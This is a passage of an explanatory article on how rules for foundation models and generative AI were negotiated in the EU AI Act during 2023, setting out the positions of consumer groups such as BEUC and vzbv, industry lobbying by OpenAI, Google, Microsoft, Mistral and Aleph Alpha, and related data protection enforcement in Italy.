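# Consumer groups and industry on generative AI rules in the EU AI Act

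## How ChatGPT entered the AI Act negotiations

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on it in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. Partway through this process, on 30 November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on almost any subject. ChatGPT is the standard example of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The Commission had written its draft with other products in mind, and for most of 2023 lawmakers argued over what rules should apply to ChatGPT and the technology behind it.

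Outside the institutions, BEUC (The European Consumer Organisation), a Brussels federation of more than 40 national consumer organisations, and its members asked for binding rules on all generative AI. The companies on the other side shared only some interests. US technology companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta had the leading models. Trade associations in Brussels, including the software and internet groups BSA and CCIA, lobbied for the industry. Two European developers, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, were trying to catch up with the Americans and feared that regulation would slow them down. Many more European firms developed no large models but used AI at work or built it into what they sold.

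The argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. GPT-4 is a model, the trained software that turns an input into an output. ChatGPT is an AI system, a product with a user interface that OpenAI built on GPT-4 and related models. The 2023 drafts use the term "foundation model" for a model like GPT-4, which is trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. The adopted Act uses "general-purpose AI model" for roughly the same thing.

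The Act also distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and put it on the market, from deployers (called "users" in the early drafts), which use it in their own activity. OpenAI is the provider of both GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A software company that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 is the provider of that tool, and the employer who buys it is the deployer. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also separates companies that fine-tune a model from companies that integrate it into a product. Much of the 2023 dispute was about which of these companies should do the work of making AI safe.

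### The 2021 proposal

In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal, the European Commission sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few practices, such as social scoring and techniques that exploit children's vulnerabilities. High-risk systems were either safety components of products such as machinery and medical devices, or systems for uses on a fixed list, including hiring and credit scoring. Providers could sell these only after meeting requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. Some other systems would have light transparency duties. The rest, by far the largest group, would have no new duties, though their providers could sign voluntary codes of conduct. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, cites the Commission's estimate that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

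In its impact assessment, the Commission had considered a broader law with mandatory requirements for every AI system, whatever the risk. It chose rules for high-risk systems only, arguing that this would keep compliance costs to a minimum. Most respondents to its public consultation had also preferred a risk-based law to blanket regulation.

A general chatbot fits badly into this scheme because the classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider states. ChatGPT can draft a birthday card or rank job applicants, but if OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, it falls under none of the listed high-risk uses, and the main remaining duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The proposal's disclosure rule for deepfakes covered realistic images, audio and video but not text, the only thing the first ChatGPT produced.

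The Commission's proposal covered the underlying model even less. Kutterer points out that suppliers of pre-trained models appeared only in a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), under which they "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the companies that built systems on their models. The Commission had assumed that the provider of a high-risk system would get the information it needed from its suppliers. That was reasonable for the narrow models of the time, which were trained for one task such as sorting images. It is less reasonable for the software house with its recruitment tool, which would have been responsible for the quality of training data it had neither chosen nor seen.

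ChatGPT was still subject to data protection and consumer law, which the proposal left in force. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT over its collection of personal data. But no one was required to examine a general-purpose model before its release.

### The Council position of December 2022

The member states had begun to address general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared. In late 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council, which rotates among governments every six months, proposed stating explicitly that the Act did not cover general-purpose AI as such. The French presidency reversed this in 2022 and extended some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency finished the text. National ambassadors approved it on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ministers adopted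 it unchanged on 6 December.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) added an Article 4b, which extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems that "may be used" for high-risk purposes or as components of high-risk systems. The requirements would bind only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and adopted an implementing act (secondary legislation over which the member states keep control) specifying how each requirement should apply. The Commission had 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to do so.

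Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. Kutterer concludes that model providers could avoid regulation through their terms of use, and AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI* (2023), a set of recommendations from a workshop of academics and civil society organisations, calls the exemption "a dangerous loophole". The exemption was somewhat narrower than that, because the exclusion had to be in good faith, it failed if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse, and a provider that learned of misuse had to act against it. A provider whose product had 100 million users within about two months could hardly claim to expect no misuse. Whether the clause would have worked as a loophole would have depended on how strictly authorities enforced these conditions.

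### Parliament's Article 28b, duty by duty

Parliament adopted its position later than the Council, so it could take ChatGPT into account. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) reported that the vote, on 14 June 2023, was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. It gave Parliament a mandate to negotiate but did not make the Act law. The Council had regulated systems and tied the duties to high-risk use, but Parliament regulated the foundation model itself, whatever its use, and put the duties directly into the Act. Under its Article 28b, providers had to meet these duties before putting a model on the market. According to CMS Law-Now's *AI Act* (2023), this applied whether they offered the model on its own, inside a product, as a service or as open source.

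The first duty required providers to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced the reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to document the risks they could not remove. The adopted Act keeps a duty to assess and mitigate risk only for the most capable models.

Under Parliament's Article 28b, providers were to use appropriate methods "such as" the involvement of independent experts, both in managing risk and in evaluating the model's performance and security. The experts were an example, though summaries often present them as a separate requirement, and a company could have complied with a good internal team. The adopted Act does not require outside experts either, but providers of the most capable models must carry out evaluations and adversarial testing, in which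 testers try to make the model misbehave.

The earlier data governance rule would have let providers train only on datasets they had suitably checked, including for their sources and possible bias. The adopted Act requires much less. Providers must document where their data came from and how they looked for bias, but there is no general rule on what they may train on.

Parliament wanted extensive technical documentation and intelligible instructions so that companies building on a model could meet their own obligations. The adopted Act includes a version of this requirement for general-purpose models, with relief for open-source ones. Parliament's Article 28b also contained duties on energy use, quality management and registration in an EU database.

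In a further paragraph, on generative AI, Parliament referred providers to the existing rule that people must know when they are interacting with an AI system. That rule requires a notice about the chatbot but no label on the text or pictures it produces, so the usual shorthand, "disclosure of AI-generated content", is imprecise. The negotiators later went further than Parliament and required providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, a duty included in the adopted Act. Parliament's accompanying requirement to train models with adequate safeguards against illegal content did not survive as a separate rule.

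The last rule, on copyright, required providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data. AlgorithmWatch objected that "sufficiently detailed" was unclear and asked for a legal act to define it. The adopted Act keeps the phrase, but the summary now follows an official template and covers all training content, copyrighted or not, so providers don't have to work out which of billions of items are under copyright.

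In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, the law firm Fieldfisher said that models such as GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if Article 28b had been in force. This is one firm's reading of a draft full of words like "appropriate", which regulators could have applied strictly or leniently.

### Trilogues and the tiered approach

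Parliament and the Council then had to merge their texts in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Council presidency, which Spain held in the second half of 2023, speaks for all the governments, but only within a mandate from their ambassadors. Officials prepare compromises in technical meetings, and politicians settle the hard points in a few long sessions. The working papers are not public, so companies and campaigners argued largely over leaks. Parliament and the Council must then formally approve any deal.

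The dates of the first four sessions below come from a Council of the EU presidency note of 17 October, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Most of the November dates come from the law firm Taylor Wessing.

- 14 June 2023: Parliament votes, and the first trilogue opens the same day.
- 18 July: second trilogue, on less controversial parts.
- 2–3 October: third trilogue; talks on how to classify high-risk systems fail.
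- 24 October: fourth trilogue; agreement on foundation models looks close.
- 9 November: a Council working group meeting breaks down over foundation models.
- 19 November: the Commission offers a compromise text.
- 27 November: another technical meeting ends without progress.
- 6–8 December: fifth trilogue, ending in a provisional deal.

In October, agreement had looked close on a tiered approach, with light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most capable. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a three-tier version from the Spanish presidency, which began with transparency requirements for every foundation model and added further requirements for "very capable" ones. The approach had clear appeal for both sides, since Parliament would get binding rules for the models it worried about most and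 the burden would, in Taylor Wessing's assessment, fall mainly on leading providers from outside Europe.

Under the Spanish presidency's draft of 5 November, every provider would document what its model could and could not do and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers in the top tier would also register their models, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. Two days later the presidency added enforcement rules. According to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission alone would investigate and could demand access to a model and impose sanctions, and top-tier models would be tested by "red teams", specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

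Negotiators had trouble deciding which models belonged in the top tier. Spain's definition referred to capabilities and performance "well above the average for foundation models". In AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp objected that such criteria measure the model but not its effects on people, since an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of harm with an average model. This is a fair objection to any threshold based on size, although a regulator needs criteria it can check before the harm occurs. The Council wanted the Commission to set the threshold within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted it in the Act itself.

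On 9 November, Council members France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left the meeting two hours early. The three countries then proposed codes of conduct without initial sanctions. By 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Council presidency would offer only codes of conduct, while Parliament would accept a code only in addition to basic obligations for all models and binding rules for those with systemic risk.

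To get past the impasse, negotiators kept the tiers and bargained over the thresholds. A presidency note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), put a model in the top tier if its training had taken more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) lowered the computing threshold to 10^25, a tenth of the earlier figure, which would cover more models, and dropped the automatic test based on business users. It also removed the standardised evaluation requirement for ordinary models, keeping it only for the top tier.

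## What consumer groups asked for and why

In 2023, BEUC wanted authorities to investigate ChatGPT under existing laws, and it wanted lawmakers to write rules for all generative AI into the AI Act. The investigations were more urgent because the Act would take years to apply and people were already using ChatGPT.

### The calls for investigation

On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American civil society group, filed a complaint about GPT-4 with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law. According to Meyer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023), CAIDP wanted the commission to halt further commercial deployment of OpenAI's models until safeguards were in place, and to require independent assessments before and after each release. The same day, in *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology*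 (2023), BEUC asked EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots, but did not ask for a halt. Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, said that waiting for the AI Act was "not good enough" given the growing concern that chatbots might deceive and manipulate people.

In April BEUC wrote to two networks through which national authorities coordinate. The first letter, of 12 April, went to the Consumer Safety Network, whose members enforce product safety law, and drew attention to mental health risks. The second, published on 24 April as *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems* (2023), went to the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network, whose members act against misleading advertising and other unfair commercial practices. Foo's *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* reports that BEUC warned that chatbots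 produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, that this could mislead consumers and result in deceptive advertising, and that children were especially vulnerable. BEUC asked the authorities to find out where such systems were already on the market and what they could do to prevent harm.

On 20 June, consumer groups across Europe asked their national authorities to open urgent investigations. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) now gives the number of countries as 14, while Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* gave it as 13. BEUC's list has 14 organisations in 13 countries, three of them outside the EU (Iceland, North Macedonia and Norway). France is the fourteenth country if UFC-Que Choisir is counted, which supported the action by publishing a warning to consumers.

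### The harms in *Ghost in the machine*

The groups timed the June call to coincide with the publication of the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023), which sets out the consumer case in the most detail. The council is independent and publicly funded. BEUC, the German consumer federation vzbv and several digital rights groups contributed to the report, so it is best read as the consumer movement's own argument.

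Much of that case concerns false output. A text generator predicts plausible words without understanding them, and people who do not know a subject will struggle to spot the errors. The council argued that better models could make this worse in one respect, since a user who has received 99 accurate answers has little reason to check the hundredth. The news site CNET had already published machine-written articles full of factual mistakes, and search chatbots had cited sources that did not exist.

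The council also worried about manipulation. Chatbots write in the first person, use emojis and imply that they have feelings. According to BEUC's summary, a company could use such a chatbot to make people feel guilty or talk them into paying for something. A platform can also use its chatbot to steer shoppers to the product it prefers to sell, because a chatbot may recommend only one coffee machine where a search engine shows several.

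If something goes wrong, consumers may not know whom to blame, because one company may assemble the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer it to the public. The council gave the example of Klarna, a payments and shopping company that planned to build ChatGPT into its service. If the recommendations were skewed, Klarna could not explain why without information from OpenAI. The council accepted that companies should warn users about a system's limits, but only in addition to other measures, because a warning on its own shifts responsibility onto the consumer.

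The report also covers bias, fraud, privacy, working conditions and energy use. BEUC's summary mentions image generators that sexualise women, particularly women of colour, far more often than men. Other items were predictions. For example, BEUC wrote that wrong medical advice "could lead to real-life harm", but cited no case. Pachl said authorities should not wait for the harm to happen, but whether they could act earlier depended on the law each of them enforced.

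### Which laws already applied

Data protection authorities could use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to collect no more than they need for a stated purpose, and to correct or delete data on request. The Norwegian Consumer Council thought general-purpose models fitted these rules badly, because developers gather enormous amounts of text before deciding what they will use it for. OpenAI conceded in its privacy policy that it might be unable to correct false statements about a person because of the technical complexity of its models.

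Consumer protection authorities could use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive practices that lead people to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The directive could cover unlabelled advertising in a chatbot's answers, or a romantic chatbot that keeps sending messages aimed at a user's known weaknesses. The council was less sure that it covers a chatbot that merely keeps people talking. The Commission suggested in its 2021 guidelines that continuing to use a service can count as a transactional decision, but these do not bind courts.

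Product safety authorities had the best legal ground for acting early. Under the General Product Safety Directive, the precautionary principle allowed them to presume a product unsafe before the science was settled. But the directive mentioned neither software nor mental health, so the council called its application to chatbots uncertain. The council expected a new regulation, due to apply from the end of 2024, to remove the doubt, but this was too optimistic. A year later, in a statement from TU Dresden (2025), Mindy Nunez Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht University, said that AI characters were "slipping through the gaps in existing product safety regulations".

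The council also wanted competition authorities to look at the market before a few firms dominated it. Microsoft, for instance, offered its Bing chatbot only to users of its Edge browser.

### What the authorities did

Italy's data protection authority acted first, temporarily restricting OpenAI's processing of Italians' personal data and opening an inquiry on 31 March 2023. This was one day after BEUC's first call, too soon to be a response to it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an opt-out from training, a way to request erasure, a new privacy notice and an age requirement. The Norwegian Consumer Council dismissed these changes as "quick fixes". An opt-out helps only people who know that a company has trained a model on their data, and OpenAI had apparently not weighed its own interests against theirs before the release.

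The authority's final decision partly supported the council's view. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described as the first on generative AI under the GDPR. The authority found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis and failed to inform users properly. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

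OpenAI challenged the decision and won. The Court of Rome suspended the order in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled all of it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements. The ruling therefore leaves open whether the training was lawful. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) says the court found that Italy "had no right to judge OpenAI at all". Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it released ChatGPT and later set one up in Ireland.

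In July 2026, the Italian authority fined another chatbot company, the American owner of Character.AI, €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. Character.AI's users, some of them minors, create virtual characters and chat with them. The authority found faults in the privacy notice, the age checks and the safeguards for minors.

European data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April 2023 to coordinate their investigations. The task force could not impose fines, and its report of May 2024 contained only preliminary views because the national investigations were still open. It did reject one defence in advance, writing that companies cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by claiming that compliance was technically impossible. That is relevant to OpenAI's statement that it might be unable to correct its model's errors about people.

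The consumer protection network did less. The European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024) mentions BEUC's April letter and the June call, and reports the authorities' view that generative AI "requires further assessment", but lists no investigation of ChatGPT or any other AI chatbot. The network was able to run large joint checks in those years, examining 399 retail websites and apps for manipulative design and 576 influencers for undisclosed advertising. It could also choose its subjects, because EU law does not oblige the authorities to act even on a formal alert from a consumer group. There appears to be no record of an investigation by the Consumer Safety Network either. In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023.

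Niko Härting, a Berlin technology lawyer, predicted much of this on the day of BEUC's first call. He said in Meyer's article that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators taking action against OpenAI while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The best reply is Pachl's point in June that existing laws apply to all products and services, "be they AI-powered or not". Negotiating a bill does not suspend those laws, and national authorities, which hold most of the enforcement powers, did not need to wait for Brussels.

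Pachl was right about what authorities were allowed to do, as the Italian order showed within a day. But Härting was predicting what EU-level bodies would do, and he was largely right about 2023. The annulment in Rome also showed a weakness in relying on national action, since one authority can act quickly and still lose years later because another had jurisdiction.

### Rules for all generative AI

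BEUC's demands on the AI Act were partly an attempt to avoid such gaps in future. Its main contribution to the trilogues was *AI and Generative AI* (2023), a position paper of 25 July. According to Mangin's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, BEUC preferred Parliament's text to the Council's on most points. BEUC wanted specific rules for generative AI in every context, high-risk or not. Deployers would have to monitor how a system affected consumers for as long as it was in use. The risk assessments would be public, with a short, less technical version explaining the remaining risks. A system whose assessment revealed a risk could go on the market only if that risk could be mitigated. Read strictly, this went beyond Parliament's Article 28b, which let providers document the risks they could not remove.

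In BEUC's letter of 2 October to policymakers, Pachl and her colleague Maryant Fernandez warned that rules for high-risk uses alone would "hardly" regulate ChatGPT or similar chatbots such as Replika, a companion app. Asking ChatGPT about a rash or confiding in Replika after a divorce is not on the Act's high-risk list, yet false advice and emotional manipulation can harm people who do these things. A ban on misuse would not help them either, because they are using the product normally.

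Under use-based rules, lawmakers could add companion apps to the list. That would work for Replika, which has a definite purpose. It would work less well for ChatGPT, which people use for companionship, medical advice and web searches. Even if lawmakers listed each of these uses, they could miss new ones.

Some of the Act's rules would have applied to chatbots in any case. People would have to know they were talking to a machine, and the drafts banned certain manipulative techniques. But the ban was narrow. In its *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), vzbv points out that Parliament's version covered only "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that consumers and authorities could almost never prove such a purpose. vzbv wanted to delete the word. It also objected to the condition that the technique must have caused a decision the person would not otherwise have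 made, which it thought impossible to prove in practice.

The Commission's original proposal automatically treated every use on the high-risk list as high-risk, but negotiators were considering a filter that would let developers decide that their own system posed no significant risk. BEUC and more than 100 other civil society organisations opposed this filter. BEUC wanted rules for generative AI to add to a strong high-risk regime, not replace it.

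### The same rules for small and large firms

By October the negotiators were moving towards the tiered approach. BEUC published *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) on 23 October, the day before the fourth trilogue. In it, Pachl called the rules under discussion "weak and unclear". BEUC objected that the method for sorting systems into tiers was so complex that neither companies nor regulators would know which duties applied. It also objected that the strict duties might cover only the products of very large companies, leaving many other systems with weak transparency requirements.

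BEUC explained the second objection in its October letter, writing that it does not matter to consumers "whether harm is caused by a small or a large company". For example, dangerous medical advice from a chatbot can hurt the person who follows it whether a start-up or a large company built the chatbot. BEUC added that a company's size is a poor guide to its future, since few people had heard of OpenAI until recently.

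The tiers in the leaked papers depended mainly on a model's capability, but BEUC's language about "big companies" blurred the difference between capability and company size. The two overlapped in practice because most small firms could not afford to train the most capable models. BEUC's argument is also stronger for the individual consumer than for the regulator. A flaw in a chatbot with 100 million users will hurt more people than the same flaw in one with 10,000, so an authority with few staff has reason to enforce the rule on the larger chatbot first. That does not show that the smaller one should be exempt. Industry emphasized a separate question, whether small firms could bear the cost.

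### Rights for consumers

BEUC also wanted people to be able to enforce the Act themselves. The Commission's proposal dealt with companies and authorities and gave consumers no way to start a case. Parliament had added several rights, and BEUC asked the negotiators to keep them.

- A right to complain to a national supervisory authority, and to take that authority to court if it failed in its duties.
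- A right to know that a high-risk system is in use.
- A right to an explanation, on request, when a deployer uses a high-risk system to make a decision with legal effects. The deployer would have to give its reasons and say what part the system played.
- A right to collective redress, through the EU's Representative Actions Directive. Consumer organisations could then seek compensation for many people at once, or a court order to stop an infringement.

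Collective redress was probably the most important of these for generative AI. The rights to information and explanation covered only high-risk systems, so an ordinary ChatGPT user would have gained nothing from them. A collective action could concern any breach of the Act, including of Article 28b. It also suits the harm a chatbot is likely to do, which may be small for each person but large in total. As vzbv noted, individual consumers often cannot enforce their rights against companies because court cases are long, expensive and technical. BEUC saw no reason to treat the AI Act differently from the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which the directive already covered.

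### Where vzbv went further

vzbv agreed with BEUC on nearly everything but looked more closely at the wording on foundation models. Where Parliament had mentioned independent experts, vzbv wanted European authorities to define "independent", so that experts with ties to the industry or a financial interest in the result would not qualify.

vzbv also objected to Parliament's definition of a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", because a future developer might get the same capabilities from less data of higher quality and so escape the law. It proposed deleting the phrase. That would have closed the gap, but the broader definition might also have covered models that nobody meant to regulate.

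Like AlgorithmWatch, vzbv described the Council's exemption for providers who excluded high-risk uses as a loophole. It argued that no provider of a general-purpose system could honestly claim to exclude such uses "in good faith".

vzbv also supported an explicit mandate for authorities to investigate any AI system that might harm consumers. Parliament's draft provided this by widening the definition of risk beyond health, safety and fundamental rights. Under such a rule, an authority that received a letter like BEUC's of April 2023 could have opened a case under the AI Act without first working out whether a chatbot was a product or a conversation a transaction.

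vzbv's most useful contribution was an account of who should be responsible for what. Some risks appear only when a company applies a model in a particular setting, and vzbv accepted that the deployer is best placed to deal with those. Others are in the model from the start. If a model is biased, every product built on it will "inherit" the bias, and often only the original developer can correct it. vzbv did not expect developers to foresee every possible application. The duty in Article 28b covered "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which vzbv took to mean the most obvious ones, such as a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb or encourages a user to commit suicide.

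## What industry asked for and why

Most of the companies and associations that lobbied on generative AI in 2023 defended the Commission's original idea that the law should regulate uses. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, compared AI models to the programming language C. He pointed out that people can write malware in C, and that governments ban the malware, not the language. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," Mensch wrote. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), Mensch thought the companies that build applications should make them safe, not the start-ups that supply the models.

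Industry had a good practical argument against placing duties on the model itself. A developer that releases a general model does not know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants or to write product descriptions. The company that builds the recruitment tool knows how the model will be used and can test the tool on real applications. Duties on the model raise the cost of both products, although only the recruitment tool is likely to do serious harm. Industry added that developers and investors could avoid the cost by leaving Europe.

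A weakness of the comparison with C is that a C program does what its author wrote, while training can leave a language model with a bias that nobody chose. As vzbv noted, the companies building on the model often cannot correct such a bias. The case for regulating uses is therefore weak for faults in the model, though it is strong for risks that arise in use. Many in industry accepted this to some degree but disagreed about what model developers should have to do.

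### The open letter of June 2023

On 30 June 2023, two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an open letter to the EU institutions. The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, the three founders of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, helped initiate the letter, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

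The executives objected that Parliament's text would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of how they were used, and would create disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They wanted the law to state only broad principles. An EU body of experts would turn those principles into rules, in dialogue with business, and adapt them as the technology and its risks became clearer.

But the executives also wrote that a duty of care in model development, standard labels for AI-generated content, and safety testing before the release of new models "must be enforced". They therefore accepted some regulation of the models themselves, since a duty to test every new model applies however it is later used. They disagreed with Parliament largely about who should write the detailed rules, and when. They did not say what penalties the expert body could impose.

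Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, shared some of their concerns. He said in Shin (2023), *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, that companies like Google had "an armada of lawyers" and would cope, while start-ups might decide not to develop AI in Europe. His argument supports easing the rules for small developers more than it supports easing them for all developers.

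### OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI began lobbying before it released ChatGPT. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper, which Perrigo (2023) later published in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not "by itself" a high-risk system. It wanted lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. It also wanted to make quick safety updates without waiting for a new official assessment. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, but he later withdrew the threat.

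In its October 2023 paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google asked that binding rules apply to general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications. For the most advanced models, it proposed that the Commission draw up a code of practice with industry and other experts.

Much of the paper argues against sorting models by size. Two models may take the same computing power to train, but one developer may have checked its data and tested the model carefully while the other did neither. Better algorithms can also achieve the same performance with less computing power. The number of users is also a poor guide, because a few people using a model in a critical sector can do more damage than millions using one for trivial tasks. Google preferred to measure performance, which it compared to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting how it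 was made.

These are fair criticisms, but Google admitted that such tests were "not commonly established or defined". A lawmaker who accepted its argument in 2023 would have given up an imperfect threshold without a replacement ready. Google also conceded that the Act should "remain open to certain non use-specific risks", which is hard to reconcile with regulating only uses.

Google accepted that developers should assess risks and suggested that they could use internal red teams. It opposed compulsory external testing because there were no settled standards, there were too few qualified testers, and testers might learn the secrets of several competing companies. It was willing to disclose how it tested its models but not the results, which would often be more useful to a company building on a model.

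Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. Google's paper rejects the other proposed tier, for general-purpose systems "at scale", and says any additional tier should depend on performance.

Microsoft was publicly more willing to accept rules for models. Its president, Brad Smith, supported obligations for "a defined class of highly capable foundation models" in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (Smith, 2023). He also wanted a voluntary international code to include licensing for such models.

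Corporate Europe Observatory obtained documents showing what Microsoft asked for in private. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not […] the technology". During the trilogues it welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models not on the market. Since Article 28b mentioned the experts only as an example, deleting the references would mainly have made it harder for a regulator to insist on an outside check. By 13 October Microsoft wanted rules for only the most capable models.

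Microsoft also wanted transparency duties, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system, to apply only to images, audio and video. If Corporate Europe Observatory's account is right, this would have exempted text chatbots, although Smith had written in June that Microsoft "fully" supported telling users. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed disclosing copyrighted training data. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions, which few consumer groups would have had the staff to produce.

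### European model developers

Aleph Alpha accepted a good deal more regulation than Mensch's comparison with C would suggest, though it is often mentioned with Mistral as an opponent of rules for foundation models. On 24 October, it and the European AI Forum, an association of AI companies, issued a joint statement on the Spanish presidency's three-tier plan. They rejected the computing threshold, which they thought was easy to circumvent and would need constant updating, but they did not object to tiers as such.

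Their own proposal would have required every developer to document its model, training data, known risks and test results, and to carry out internal red-teaming. A developer that published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no further duties. Developers of closed models would also have needed external red-teaming before release, by testers approved by the EU's planned AI Office, and independent audits afterwards. The proposal was stricter than anything Google offered, and would have put the heaviest duties on companies such as OpenAI, which had kept GPT-4 closed.

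Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, also wanted the rules to favour open models. In *Grassroots innovation in open models*, it asked lawmakers to protect free sharing by researchers and independent developers, but supported "robust oversight" of models released commercially.

### The French, German and Italian paper

In early November, according to Agence Europe, France, Germany and several other member states argued that the Act should regulate AI systems according to their risk rather than regulate foundation models. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They said the risks lay in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", and proposed to regulate general-purpose systems but not the models underlying them. They opposed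 "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any two-tier approach, and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

1. Each developer would write a model card, a document explaining how its model works and what it can and cannot do. The card might give the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and security tests by red teams.
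2. Developers would follow codes of conduct, based on principles that the G7 countries were drawing up and on the draft Act's article on voluntary codes.
3. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and "could" check how developers applied the cards. Companies would be able to report breaches to it, and it would publish suspected violations.
4. There would be no sanctions at first. After an observation period, if developers repeatedly breached the transparency requirements and failed to correct the problem, the EU could create a system of sanctions, following an impact assessment.

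The three governments stated that defining a model card and making it available was "the mandatory element". The card had to include the information needed to understand the model, but they gave bias studies and red-teaming only as examples of what it might contain. A developer that had done little testing could apparently have complied by saying so. The governments also did not commit the EU to having anyone check the cards. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that sanctions could follow repeated breaches, but under the governments' paper the EU would first have had to set up those sanctions. Until it did, however long that took, a developer that ignored the mandatory element would have risked only bad publicity.

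The governments feared that strict rules would harm European companies such as Aleph Alpha, according to DW. Yet they asked for weaker rules than Aleph Alpha had accepted less than four weeks earlier, when it supported external tests and audits for closed models.

The paper deepened the deadlock because Spain needed the member states' support for any deal. Three countries cannot block a law under the Council's voting rules, but these three had almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more country to join them. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had said on 15 November that leaving the rules on foundation models to a future AI body and secondary legislation might end the impasse, but that this was "not the desired scenario".

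### How the associations responded
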